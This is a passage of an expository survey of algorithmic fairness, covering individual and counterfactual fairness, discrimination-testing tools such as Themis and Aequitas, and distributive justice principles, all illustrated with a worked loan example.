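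The condition uses probabilities because a yes-or-no rule can rarely meet it. Suppose the loan program counts an income of $40,000 or more as high, and the distance between two applicants is the difference in their incomes divided by $20,000, up to a maximum of 1. Applicants with $39,000 and $41,000 are 0.1 apart, but the program refuses one and lends to the other, so the distance between their treatments is 1, more than the 0.1 the condition allows. Moving the cutoff creates the same problem for another pair. If incomes form a continuous range, one can go from the poorest applicant to the richest in steps so small that the condition never allows the answer to change from no to yes, so everyone must get the same answer.

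A lottery solves this if the chance of a loan rises evenly from 0 at $30,000 to 1 at $50,000. The two applicants then have chances of 0.45 and 0.55, which differ by exactly the permitted 0.1. But someone with $49,000 may be refused while someone with $31,000 gets a loan, and not everyone would call that fairer than a cutoff. Fleisher reports an objection by Johnson and Jordan that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would also forbid useful sharp limits, such as a minimum driving age.

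Many lotteries satisfy the condition, including one that gives every applicant the same chance. Dwork and colleagues choose the one with the lowest expected loss for the decision-maker, and linear programming can find it efficiently. For the lender's 200 applicants, the program includes a limit for each of the 19,900 pairs. The design also reflects distrust of the decision-maker. In Dwork and colleagues' example, an advertising network holds people's data and assigns them to categories under the condition, while the credit card company states only which assignments it prefers.

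Requiring similar people to be treated alike rules out unfairness that equal group averages can hide. If height and group are irrelevant to the measure of similarity, a program that favours tall applicants in group A and short ones in group B violates this requirement, even if it selects both groups at the same rate. The requirement guarantees similar selection rates only when the groups are close on the measure.

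### Where the measure of similarity comes from

Whether the original loan program passes depends on d. It passes if the lender's measure puts high-income and low-income applicants at the maximum distance of 1, but fails if a regulator decides that a low-income applicant who has always paid the rent is close to a high-income one.

Dwork and colleagues regard finding a measure of similarity as one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. Some institutions already use something like this, such as the credit scores used by lenders. Machine learning could help to set distances between members of the same group, but comparisons across groups may need human judgement. In the 2025 paper *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau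 and colleagues complain that practitioners often adopt whatever measure is available. Many use the final layer of the model, which comes close to using the model to justify its own decisions.

Several researchers have tried to learn the measure of similarity from people who recognise similar cases but cannot write down a formula. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019), Ilvento asks a fair-minded "arbiter" a limited number of questions and works out distances from a few representative individuals. For example, if one applicant is 0.5 from a representative and another is 0.2 from the same representative, the two must be at least 0.3 apart, so the arbiter does not have to compare them directly. Ilvento then extends the results to people the arbiter has never seen.

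Other methods use different evidence. According to Fleisher, the two methods in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020), by Mukherjee and colleagues, can learn from human feedback or from groups of examples that people have identified as similar. Gillen and colleagues need only an arbiter who can point out unfair decisions, and Jung and colleagues collect judgments about whether one person should be treated better than another.

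Ilvento's method needs a few answers to the question "how far apart are these two people?" and perfectly consistent answers to its easier questions. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) remove both requirements in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*. They ask experts only whether person i is more similar to j or to k, and they allow for mistakes. In their model, the expert usually names the closer person but errs more often when the distances are nearly equal. If the squared distance from i is 1 to j and 2 to k, the expert names j with probability e²/(e + e²), or 73%.

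The method works backwards from many such answers to the distances that make them most likely. It assumes that the true measure is a weighted distance over people's recorded features, and it estimates the weights in two stages:

1. A ranking algorithm treats each pair of people as one item and produces a rough estimate of every distance.
2. Gradient descent, which improves an estimate in small steps, starts from the rough version and adjusts the weights to fit the answers better.

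The rough start matters because gradient descent from an arbitrary point might not converge quickly. Olson and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true measure as the numbers of people and steps grow. In their experiments, a model trained to be fair by the estimated measure was similarly fair by the true one. The proof assumes that the measure has a particular form and that the experts' errors are random.

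Even with a known measure of similarity, no method that learns from a sample of people can guarantee the condition for every pair in the population, as Kim, Reingold and Rothblum point out in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018). Their weaker version requires it only on average within each of many chosen sets of pairs.

### Counterfactual fairness

A measure of similarity compares one applicant with another. Kusner and colleagues instead compare an applicant with the same person as she would have been in another group, including whatever the group would have changed about her. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with inputs x and group a, and for every decision y and every other group a′:

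P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides concern the same person. U stands for her background factors, which her group does not affect. The arrow means setting the group to a given value and updating everything that depends on it.

The calculation needs a causal model, which consists of the background factors, the observed variables and an equation that produces each observed variable from its causes. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) illustrates this with a simple model in which the group affects an input and the input affects the outcome. The loan example fits this pattern if group membership affects income. Suppose each applicant has a background score U between 0 and 100, spread evenly in both groups, that covers everything else that influences pay. Employers treat group B worse, so a member of A has a high income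 if U is above 40, and a member of B only if it is above 70. This reproduces the 60 and 30 high-income applicants. For a low-income applicant in B whom the program refused, the calculation has three steps:

1. **Abduction** infers the background factors from the facts. Since she has a low income in group B, her U is somewhere between 0 and 70, with every value equally likely.
2. **Action** changes the group. As a member of A she would need a U above only 40 for a high income.
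3. **Prediction** works out the consequences. Her U is between 40 and 70 with probability 30/70, so she would have had a 43% chance of a high income, and therefore of a loan.

Her actual chance was zero, so the program is not counterfactually fair. Flipping the group recorded in her file would not change the result, because the program never receives it. An automated test that flips one input field leaves her income unchanged, although under this model her income is low partly because of her group.

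A rule can also be counterfactually fair but fail the flipping test. Suppose the lender learns exact incomes, uses them to calculate each applicant's U within their own group, and lends to everyone whose U is above 55. This rule is counterfactually fair under the model because changing an applicant's group doesn't change their U. It fails the flipping test because the same income implies a higher U in B than in A. Each group gets 45 loans. Compared with the original program, 15 low-income applicants in B replace 15 high-income applicants in A, and the number of loans repaid falls from 72 of 90 to 63 of 90.

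Kusner and colleagues accept such losses because they do not trust the true label as a standard. If prejudice lowers the incomes of group B and low incomes cause defaults, accurate predictions of default will reproduce the effects of that prejudice. They recommend basing decisions only on factors that the protected attribute does not cause. A lender may answer that low income is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, whatever caused it. Kusner and colleagues mention variants of the definition that treat only some causal routes from group to decision as unfair, but someone still has to decide which routes are unfair.

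"Counterfactual Fairness" tests its definition on data about 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from admission test scores and earlier grades. It assumes that race and sex affect all of these marks. One fair model inferred each student's underlying "knowledge" and used only that. Another used the difference between each mark and the mark predicted from race and sex.

| Model | What it uses | Prediction error |
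|---|---|---|
| Full | Marks, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Marks only | 0.894 |
| Fair, from differences | Marks with the estimated effects of race and sex removed | 0.918 |
| Fair, from knowledge | Inferred knowledge only | 0.929 |

Accuracy fell only slightly. When Kusner and colleagues simulated students with a different race, the full model's predictions shifted, and the unaware model's shifted less. Changing sex made little difference because sex had only a weak effect on marks. The simulation assumed that the causal model with "knowledge" was correct, so it could not test whether it was.

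No data can fully show that. A model in which what an applicant would earn in group A has nothing to do with what she would earn in group B also gives 60 and 30 high-income applicants, but the refused applicant's chance of a loan as a member of A would be 60% instead of 43%. Nobody appears in both groups, so we cannot tell from income records which model is right. Kusner and colleagues concede that such assumptions are in general impossible to falsify, even with experiments on every variable, and advise treating causal models as provisional. They also cite a method for being approximately fair under several competing models at once.

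According to Chen and colleagues, individual fairness corresponds to counterfactual fairness if the similarity measure rates a person as close to her counterfactual self, and to the flipping test if the measure compares people only on their unprotected inputs.

### What makes a criterion individual

Ben-David and colleagues ask what formally separates individual criteria from group ones. They first argue that fairness always involves comparison. A university that rejects a student who later excels elsewhere has made a mistake, but the student has a better claim of unfairness if the university admitted a friend with lower grades. They then propose that whenever an individual criterion is violated, a small, finite set of people and decisions must be enough to prove it, no matter who else applied.

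Two applicants at distance 0.1 whose chances of a loan differ by 0.2 are enough to show that a program violates the individual criterion, whoever else applies. Statistical parity, however, depends on the whole pool of applicants. The loan program's rates of 60% and 30% would become equal if another 75 high-income people from group B applied and got loans, even though the program and its earlier decisions would be unchanged. An applicant in B therefore cannot prove a violation of statistical parity by pointing to particular people.

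Proving that a program violates an individual criterion can take more than two people. Ben-David and colleagues suggest a criterion under which anyone whose features lie between those of approved applicants should also be approved. With two features, such as income and savings, proving a violation takes up to four people, as many as three approved applicants and the refused one whose features lie between theirs. Counterfactual fairness fits their account badly, since a program can violate it with a single applicant, who is compared only with a hypothetical version of herself.

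They also want a criterion to identify who was mistreated, which the Lipschitz condition does not do. Suppose a lender approves one of ten similar applicants and refuses nine. The decisions violate the condition, but that doesn't show whether the nine were wronged or the one was lucky. The smallest change that would satisfy the condition is to refuse the tenth applicant too, which helps nobody. Meritocratic fairness, another family of individual criteria, does identify who was mistreated, because it requires that a program never prefer a less qualified person to a more qualified one. Fleisher worries about this approach because oppression affects who gets to become qualified.

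### Objections to similar treatment as a definition

Fleisher accepts that similar treatment is often a sound requirement but denies that it defines fairness. A college-admissions system that rejects everyone treats similar people identically, so it satisfies the Lipschitz condition under any measure, but applicants who could have succeeded can still complain. People can also complain if a tool's makers add the same unjustified amount to everyone's risk score. This leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so a tool that met the condition before still meets it under the statistical distance.

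A defender could say that these systems are wrong in some other way, perhaps unjust, but not unfair. Fleisher replies that a rejected applicant who called the system unfair would be using the word correctly, and that a notion of fairness that permits such decisions would be less useful for making software ethical. Ben-David and colleagues lean the other way because, on their account, someone is mistreated only if someone else is better off. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, avoids the dispute by treating the condition as necessary for fairness but not sufficient. Whether or not "unfair" is the right word, an engineer who checks only this condition will miss a program that treats everyone equally badly.

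Fleisher next objects that averaging many human arbiters' judgements removes random errors but leaves the biases the arbiters share. The objection applies to the method of Olson and colleagues, which assumes random errors. If most experts see applicants from different ethnic groups as less alike than they are, collecting more answers will only bring the estimate closer to their prejudiced view. Fleisher suggests adding group criteria as a second check, because a bias too small to notice in any one pair of applicants may be visible in the totals.

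The most damaging objection to treating individual fairness as a definition of fairness is that its similarity measure depends on earlier moral judgements. Fleisher describes a university whose program has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants. Its predictions of success are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. Another university adds points to black applicants' test scores, partly because the test may be biased, so that a score of 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant's 1400. Each program satisfies the Lipschitz condition under some similarity measure, so only a prior view about when it is fair to consider race can distinguish them. Philosophers have long made the same objection to the maxim "treat like cases alike".

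The best reply, which Fleisher finds promising, is to use the measure only to combine people's judgements about which differences matter. The condition can then be used to find decisions that conflict with those judgements. Used this way, the condition is a useful test of consistency, but it no longer explains what fairness is.

Eva adds that if a learning algorithm chooses the features, one must then ask whether that algorithm is fair, which leads to a regress. Equally accurate algorithms may also yield different measures of similarity. He prefers a group criterion that needs no such measure, called base rate tracking, under which the gap between two groups' average scores should equal the gap between their base rates. With scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the loan program passes because it averages 0.56 in A and 0.38 in B, exactly the base rates. But if the lender swapped the scores of one high-income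 and one low-income applicant in B, the average would not change. Eva answers that other group criteria would detect many such swaps and that a single swap does the group no injustice. The high-income applicant would still have a good complaint, which can be found only by comparing individuals.

Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. Bridget and Claire have equal grades and both scored 1300 on the admissions test. Bridget volunteers for charity, Claire wins science competitions, and the committee cannot choose between them. Claire retakes the test and scores 1320, but the committee still cannot choose. If each applicant had a numerical distance from an ideal student, Bridget's distance would have to equal Claire's both before and after the retake, yet Claire's would have to be smaller after it, which is impossible.

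The argument depends on reading "cannot choose" as "exactly equal", and a defender could accept approximate distances. A measure that put Bridget and Claire at 0.20 from the ideal and the improved Claire at 0.19 would slightly misstate the committee's view, but it could still show that something is wrong when a program gives Bridget a 0.9 chance and Claire 0.7. Fleisher considers replacing the numbers with a partial ranking, which would leave some pairs unranked. A ranking would constrain programs less, because it does not record how large a difference is.

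## Testing software for discrimination

Ordinary software testing runs a program on chosen inputs and checks whether the outputs are correct. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) adapted this method to fairness in *Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination*. They defined one score for a group criterion and another for an individual criterion, and built a tool, Themis, that generates tests to estimate both. Themis does not need the program's code. It treats the program as a function that takes a list of values, such as an applicant's income band, age band and race, and returns yes or no.

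### Two discrimination scores

The group discrimination score measures departure from statistical parity as the gap between the highest and lowest selection rates. A program that lends to 65% of applicants of one race and 23% of another scores 0.42. To check race and age together, the tester treats every combination of the two as a separate group.

The causal discrimination score is the share of inputs whose result changes when the tester changes only the protected attribute. If S is the program and P is the protected attribute, or a set of them:

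- Group score = highest selection rate − lowest selection rate, across the values of P
- Causal score = share of inputs k for which some input k′ differs from k only in P and S(k′) ≠ S(k)

A causal score of 0.13 for race means that 13% of possible applicants would get a different result if the tester changed their race and nothing else.

Unlike checking whether a loan program makes correct decisions, measuring its causal score does not require knowing who would repay. The tester enters the same applicant twice, once in group A and once in group B, and compares the outputs. The program fails for this applicant if the outputs differ and passes if they match, even if both are wrong, so a program that refuses everyone scores 0. The test assumes that the program always gives the same output for the same input. A lottery, which the Lipschitz condition often requires, could give the two entries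 different results by chance.

### Possible applicants and actual applicants

Galhotra and colleagues proved that the group score never exceeds the causal score when the tester counts every possible input. For example, if there are 100 combinations of values for everything except race, the full set of inputs contains each combination once with every race. If the program approves 65 of them for one race and 23 for another, it must approve at least 42 for the first race but not for the second. Changing only race changes the result for those 42, so the causal score is at least 0.42. The causal score can be much higher than the group score, because opposite biases, such as favouring tall applicants of one race and short applicants of another, cancel out only in the group score.

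The theorem can fail if the tester counts only some of the possible inputs. Suppose the loan program's input form has two fields, income (high or low) and group (A or B), and the program approves applicants with high incomes regardless of group. Across the four possible inputs, the selection rate is 50% in both groups, so the group score is 0. The causal score is also 0, because changing an applicant's group never changes the decision. Among the 200 actual applicants, however, the selection rates are 60% in A and 30% in B, so the group score is 0.3 while the causal score is still 0. The proof doesn't apply to these applicants because high incomes are twice as common in A as in B.

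Galhotra and colleagues use "apparent discrimination" for a discrimination score computed over only part of the input domain. Themis can estimate it if the user supplies a realistic set of inputs. Their example is the software that Amazon used in 2016 to choose areas for free same-day delivery. The software did not consider race, but it left out minority neighbourhoods because race was correlated with the inputs it did use. A test that flipped only race would have found nothing wrong, but comparing selection rates across real neighbourhoods would have revealed the gap.

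### How Themis estimates the scores

Testing every possible input is rarely feasible. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, describe a dataset with 19 features and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ possible inputs, which would take about 130 years to run at a million tests a second. Themis therefore works from a sample:

1. **Schema.** The user lists the program's inputs and the values each can take. Continuous quantities such as age have to be divided into ranges. The user also chooses a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error.
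2. **Random inputs.** For the causal score, Themis picks a random value for every field and runs the program. It then tries other values of the protected attribute, stopping as soon as the output changes. For the group score, it fixes the group, fills in the other fields at random and counts the favourable outputs.
3. **Stopping rule.** If a share p of the r samples so far shows discrimination, the margin of error is z√(p(1 − p)/r), where z depends on the confidence level. Themis stops when this falls below the user's limit. At 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05, it needs about 664 samples if p is 0.5 but only 239 if p is 0.1.
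4. **Caching.** Themis stores every result. A run that helped to test for race can be used again to test for race and age together.
5. **Pruning.** Users can also ask which sets of inputs the program discriminates on by more than some threshold. With 13 inputs there are 8,191 sets to consider. But adding an attribute to a set can never lower either score. The causal score, for instance, can only rise when the tester is free to change more fields. Once Themis finds that a program exceeds the threshold for race, it can skip every larger set that includes race.

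### What Themis found

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 instances of eight software systems, trained on different data or with different settings. They used two datasets, one of census records, from which the systems predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of German credit records. Eight instances used standard machine learning, and the other twelve came from four published methods for avoiding discrimination by race or gender.

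These are some of the scores for the census data.

| Instance | Race: group | Race: causal | Gender: group | Gender: causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree constrained on gender | 36.55% | 38.40% | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Decision tree constrained on race | 2.28% | 1.78% | 5.84% | 5.80% |
| Naive Bayes constrained on gender | 2.43% | 2.91% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Naive Bayes constrained on race | 0.08% | 0.08% | 35.20% | 34.50% |
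| Highest among four standard models | 0.74% | 2.80% | 0.26% | 0.32% |

Brun and Meliou used the decision tree in the first row to illustrate a requirement with unwanted side effects. Its designers constrained it not to discriminate by gender, and they succeeded as measured by the group score. But changing only a person's gender still changed the result for 11% of inputs, and changing only race did so for 38%. None of the standard models, which had no fairness constraint, scored above 3% for race. The version of the naive Bayes classifier (a simple statistical model) that was constrained on race discriminated heavily by gender.

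Some group scores in the table are slightly higher than the causal scores beside them. The theorem rules this out for exact scores, but these scores are estimates from random samples, so sampling error could explain the differences.

The highest causal score, 98.1%, was for country and race together in a standard model, although the same model scored only 0.05% for race alone. The scores differ partly because the definition counts an input if any other combination of country and race changes the result, so one unusual combination that the model treats differently can be enough to count almost every input. A high score for several attributes together shows that the model is sensitive to them, but a typical change of country or race might not affect the result.

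When Galhotra and colleagues looked for every set of inputs with a score of at least 75%, pruning cut the number of tests by an average factor of 2,849 for the group score and 148 for the causal score. A few very large savings dominate these averages, and the geometric means are 151 and 26. In the best case, pruning cut 6.1 million tests to 461, while in the worst it cut the number by only about a sixth. Pruning saves the most tests on programs that discriminate most, because Themis finds small sets above the threshold early and can skip many larger ones.

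### Searching for discriminating inputs

Random testing is a sound way to estimate a score, but it finds examples of discrimination slowly. Developers want these examples so they can see what goes wrong and retrain the model on corrected cases. In *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) ran random tests on a standard classifier that predicted income, and only 0.18% of the tests revealed discrimination by gender.

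Their tool, Aequitas, searches in two phases. The global phase samples inputs at random. If 1% of inputs are discriminating, 459 samples give a 99% chance of finding at least one. The local phase then makes small changes, such as adding or subtracting 1, to the unprotected fields of each discriminating input it found. The idea is that most models give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the neighbours of a discriminating input probably discriminate too. In its most advanced version, Aequitas learns which fields and changes have worked and tries those more often. Across six classifiers, it found on average 9.6 times as many discriminating inputs as random testing.

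Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018) adapted symbolic execution in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*. Symbolic execution treats a run of a program as a path through a series of conditions and looks for inputs that follow other paths. A learned model often has no readable conditions, so their method first builds a small decision tree that imitates the model near one input. If that input's path through the tree is "income above $40,000 and savings below $5,000", the method reverses one condition and asks a solver for an input that fits the new path. After it finds discrimination, it reverses the conditions that matter least to the model's decision, in the hope that the new input will also reveal discrimination.

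Agarwal and colleagues also found that Themis's code produced duplicate tests, which they removed before comparing the tools. On average, 30.3% of their tests revealed discrimination, compared with 6.4% of Themis's. In a test for sex discrimination on census data, their method found 462 cases in 1,000 tests and Themis found one in 990. Themis did better on a fraud dataset, where it found three cases and their method found none.

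These methods work less well on neural networks. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a search designed for them. The search uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change with a small change to each input. The global phase uses the gradient to move an input towards the point where the two versions of a person get different results. The local phase changes the fields that affect the output least, so that the new input is likely to reveal discrimination too. On tables of data, the search found about 25 times as many discriminating inputs as earlier methods, but it requires the tester to see inside the network.

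Later work has mostly improved one part of this design:

- **Access.** *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022) replaced symbolic execution, which is slow on large models, with a search that repeatedly mutates promising inputs and needs only the model's predicted probabilities. *MAFT* (2024) brought a gradient-style search to models whose internals the tester cannot see.
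- **Starting points.** Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, train a second model on data with the protected attribute changed. They start from people about whom the two models disagree. Adding this step to four existing tools produced 1.68 times as many discriminating inputs on average.
- **Related attributes.** Du and Chen estimate which unprotected feature has the strongest causal link to the protected one, such as marital status for age, and use it to guide an existing tool. This improved the tool in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons and took at most about 270 seconds longer.

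Du and Chen's gain comes partly from a looser definition of discrimination, which allows the two people in a pair to differ in the related feature as well as the protected one. If a young single person and an older married person get different results, the cause may be marital status alone, and a strict flipping test would not count that as discrimination by age.

The older tools remain in use. In the 2026 study *Fairness Invariants*, Themis still finds the discriminating inputs for neural networks.

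Finding more discriminating inputs shows that the search is better, not that the model is less fair. When Aequitas tested a classifier designed to be fair, 70% of the inputs it generated were discriminating, but only an estimated 3.9% of all possible inputs were. Comparing two models by the number of discriminating inputs found is therefore misleading unless the tester also estimates their share of all possible inputs.

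The cases are more useful for retraining. Udeshi and colleagues added only some of the cases that Aequitas found to the training data, because adding all of them would have made the data unrepresentative. The share of discriminating inputs fell by 43% on average. It fell by 94% for one decision tree, from 0.48% to 0.027%, but only from 3.9% to 2.9% for the classifier designed to be fair.

### The objection that the people are impossible

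Test generators can produce records of people who could not exist. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 10-year-old who gets a loan. If the model discriminates only among such people, it may never harm anyone, and retraining it on them may be wasted effort. The problem affects the flipping step as well as the search, because changing only the sex of a man recorded as a "husband" produces a female husband.

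Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *FairLay-ML*. They took 100 random tests of a model that predicts income from census data, with sex as the protected attribute, and adjusted related fields by hand to make each pair realistic. In one test, the model predicted an income above $50,000 for a black male cleaner who worked 80 hours a week. The prediction fell below $50,000 when they changed only his sex, and rose above it again when they also changed "husband" to "wife".

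Simple flipping raised a false alarm in 20.4% of the cases that were fair after adjustment and missed discrimination in 27.5% of the cases that were unfair after adjustment. These rates are rough because they come from only 100 tests of one dataset, but they show that unrealistic pairs can lead a test to miss discrimination or to report it where there is none.

*Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) recommends rules that exclude test cases describing impossible people, such as married people below a certain age. These rules remove obvious absurdities, but someone has to write them for each application.

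Xiao and colleagues instead train a generative network to produce records that resemble the real data, then search those records near the model's boundary between yes and no. Compared with six earlier methods, theirs found on average 9.4 times as many discriminating inputs, and the inputs were about 20% closer to the real data by their measures. The starting person is more plausible, but the method still creates the second person by changing only the protected attribute, so it can produce a record that lists a woman as a husband.

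*Fairness Invariants* deals with that problem for hand-written programs by updating the fields that depend on the protected attribute. This brings the test closer to counterfactual fairness, and the tester again has to decide what the attribute causes. Yu and colleagues found disagreement about this when they asked 17 students to construct realistic counterparts. Some thought that a separated person could still be recorded as a husband or wife. Others thought that changing someone's country of origin made the two people too different to compare.

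Galhotra and colleagues also reply that restricting tests to realistic inputs can hide discrimination. This is convincing if the question is whether the program uses the protected attribute. A program that rates a female husband lower than a male one is clearly sensitive to sex, or to the odd combination, and a developer would want to know. The reply is weaker if the question is how many people the program harms, because the share of possible inputs on which it discriminates gives an 80-hour-a-week cleaner from an unknown country the same weight as the most typical applicant. To estimate harm, the tester needs a sample of actual applicants and a defensible rule for adjusting related fields.

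### Changing a name or a group word in a prompt

The same test works on software that handles language. Brun and Meliou used Google Translate to translate "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." into Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, and back into English. The result was "She is a nurse. He is a doctor."

Most tests of language systems use templates, which are sentences with a blank for a name or a group word. In a 2018 study that Chen and colleagues describe, Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote 11 templates and filled the blanks with names and phrases associated with women or men, or with African Americans or European Americans. They then compared the emotion scores that different systems gave to sentences that differed in a single word. Smith and colleagues (2022) use templates in a similar way to test language models. Their set covers 13 demographic attributes, and they compare either the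 model's outputs or the probabilities it assigns.

Templates are easy to control but simpler than real text, where changing a person's gender may require changing several words. Asyrofi and colleagues' BiasFinder looks for every word that refers to the same person, so that "his" changes along with "he". Another tool, MT-NLP, discards altered sentences that a fluency measure rates as unnatural. Zhang and colleagues extended their gradient search to neural networks that classify text. With a list of group words that included 160 values for country, the search found 2.68 times as many discriminating texts as random replacement. Retraining the networks on these texts reduced discrimination by about 60%.

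A first name can suggest age and social class as well as sex or ethnicity, so if changing the name changes the software's answer, testers cannot tell from that alone which of these caused it. Trying many names for each group reduces the risk that one unusual name explains the result.

A chatbot's answers are harder to compare than yes-or-no decisions, because two replies can differ in wording without treating anyone worse. Galhotra and colleagues allow for such outputs with a distance function that scores the difference between any two outputs from 0 to 1, but someone has to choose the function. Liu and colleagues compared the diversity, politeness and sentiment of chatbots' replies, and how often the replies mentioned careers or family.

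Wan and colleagues' BiasAsker (2023) avoids some of this difficulty by using direct questions. It tests for absolute bias, where a system's answer rates one group as better than another, and relative bias, where its answers to the same question differ by group. Its data cover 841 social groups and 8,110 properties, and pairing each group with each property would give about 6.8 million questions.

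Many chatbots also vary their answers from one run to the next, so a single changed answer is weak evidence of discrimination. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) points out that searches for discriminating cases usually report that such cases exist, without showing whether the gap between groups is statistically significant. Suppose a chatbot recommends a loan in 72 of 100 runs when the applicant has a man's name and in 64 of 100 when the applicant has a woman's name. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the eight-point gap is about 6.6 points, so chance could easily explain it. With 1,000 runs for each name and the same rates, the standard error falls to about two points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

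## Distributive fairness: what makes an outcome fair

Most definitions of fairness, including causal and group discrimination scores, compare what people receive. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, classify 16 of the 20 measures they list as distributive and the other four as procedural. A distributive measure presupposes a view about who should receive what, and philosophers of distributive justice disagree about that. Their disagreement matters most when there is not enough for everyone. Suppose the lender has money for exactly 90 loans, the number its program makes now, so that lending to one applicant means refusing another.

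### Who should get the 90 loans

*From fair predictions to just decisions* (2022) turns four common principles (equality, desert, need and efficiency) into rules that an institution could use to allocate a scarce good.

**Equality.** The lender cannot give everyone a loan, so the nearest thing to equal treatment is a lottery in which each applicant has a 45% chance. Each group gets about 45 loans, and about 42 of the 90 borrowers repay, compared with 72 under the present program. Equality can also mean equal results, in which case the lender makes the loans that bring people's final positions closest together.

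**Desert.** A person may have a stronger claim because of what she contributed, the effort she made or the burdens she bore. The paper suggests that in lending, the probability of repayment could stand for desert. Ranking applicants by that probability reproduces the present program, with 60 loans in A and 30 in B. But desert may depend only on what people control, and income depends partly on luck.

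Under the principle of **need**, the worse off someone is, the stronger her claim. If low income indicates need, the lender draws lots among the 110 low-income applicants. About 33 loans go to A and 57 to B, and only 18 borrowers repay.

Under **efficiency**, the loans go where they add the most to some total. If that total is money repaid, this again reproduces the present program. If it is the benefit to borrowers, the lender needs to know what each applicant would do with the money.

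The philosopher Derek Parfit's priority view resembles distribution according to need but also considers how much a person would gain. It gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. A loan that will probably end in default may do a poor applicant no good, so this view need not recommend it. Sufficientarians want everyone to reach some minimum and tolerate inequality above it.

The American philosopher John Rawls defended two further principles that software researchers often cite. Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their social background. This goes further than formal equality of opportunity, which only requires an institution to judge everyone by the relevant qualifications. The loan program meets the formal version if income is a relevant qualification, since it ignores everything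 else. It may still fail Rawls's version if people in B had less chance to earn a high income.

Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities only when they work to the greatest benefit of the worst off. To apply it to the loans, suppose a repaid loan improves a borrower's position by 1 and a default worsens it by 1. A loan to a high-income applicant then brings an average gain of 0.6, and a loan to a low-income applicant an average loss of 0.6. Group B gains 18 points in total from the present program, gains 9 if it receives 15 more loans, and loses about 11 under the lottery. The present program, though unequal, is therefore the best of the three for the worse-off group. If defaults did not harm borrowers, the 15 extra loans would be best for B, which would gain 27 points, compared with 24 from the present program and about 17 from the lottery. Rawls meant his principle for the basic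 institutions of a society, so it is at best a loose guide for one lender.

Luck egalitarians hold that no one should be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference from Rawls with four job applicants. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Rawls's principle gives Alice and Bob the same prospects. The economist John Roemer instead measures effort by a person's rank within their own group because, in his view, nobody is responsible for how well their group does overall. By this measure, Alice and Ben should have the same prospects because each ranks first among applicants of their sex, and Bob may do worse than Alice.

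Under Roemer's rule, the lender makes 45 loans in each group, starting with the highest incomes. The loans go to 45 high-income applicants in A, and to all 30 high-income applicants and 15 low-income applicants in B. The counterfactually fair rule that used each applicant's background score produced the same split.

| Principle | Loans in A | Loans in B | Loans repaid | Formal criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
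| Equal treatment (lottery) | 45 | 45 | 42 | Statistical parity |
| Desert, judged by chance of repaying | 60 | 30 | 72 | Conditional statistical parity, given income |
| Need, judged by low income | 33 | 57 | 18 | No parity between the groups as a whole |
| Fair equality of opportunity, if repaying shows talent and willingness | 49 | 41 | 65 | Equalized odds |
| Difference principle, if defaults hurt as much as repaid loans help | 60 | 30 | 72 | None that expresses the principle |
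| Luck egalitarianism, judged by rank within the group | 45 | 45 | 63 | Statistical parity; also counterfactual fairness under the earlier causal model |

Very different allocations can satisfy the same criterion. For example, the lottery and the luck egalitarian rule both satisfy statistical parity, but they allocate loans to different people for different reasons.

### How researchers match principles to formulas

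Heidari and colleagues offer the most exact account of how a formula expresses a principle. They split a person's features into those she is morally accountable for and those she is not, and leave it to society to decide which are which. They then define her advantage from a decision:

u = a − d

Here a is the benefit she actually gets and d is the benefit she ought to get, given what she is accountable for. Equality of opportunity requires that people with the same d have the same chances of each level of u, whatever their other features. The luck egalitarian version applies this requirement to people with the same rank on d within their own groups.

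Putting different values into this definition produces different fairness criteria:

- **Statistical parity** follows if everyone deserves the same (d is constant) and a is the decision. All that can differ between groups is how often people get the loan.
- **Equalized odds** follows if d is the true label and a is the decision. A creditworthy applicant who is refused has an advantage of −1, and a borrower who defaults has an advantage of +1. These errors must be equally likely in each group.
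- **Predictive parity**, applied to both favourable and unfavourable predictions, follows in the luck egalitarian version if d is the prediction and a is the true label.

Predictive parity rests on the strangest assumptions of the three. Heidari and colleagues give the example of an online course with a difficult oral exam, where students who fail must wait a year to retake it. Software predicts from each student's study habits whether she would pass, and she uses the prediction to decide when to sit the exam. The assumptions hold here because students are responsible for how they studied and the prediction itself gives them no benefit. They do not hold in lending, where the prediction decides who gets the money. They also fail for a risk score that influences whether a defendant stays in jail, so on this account equality of opportunity does not support Northpointe's defence of COMPAS.

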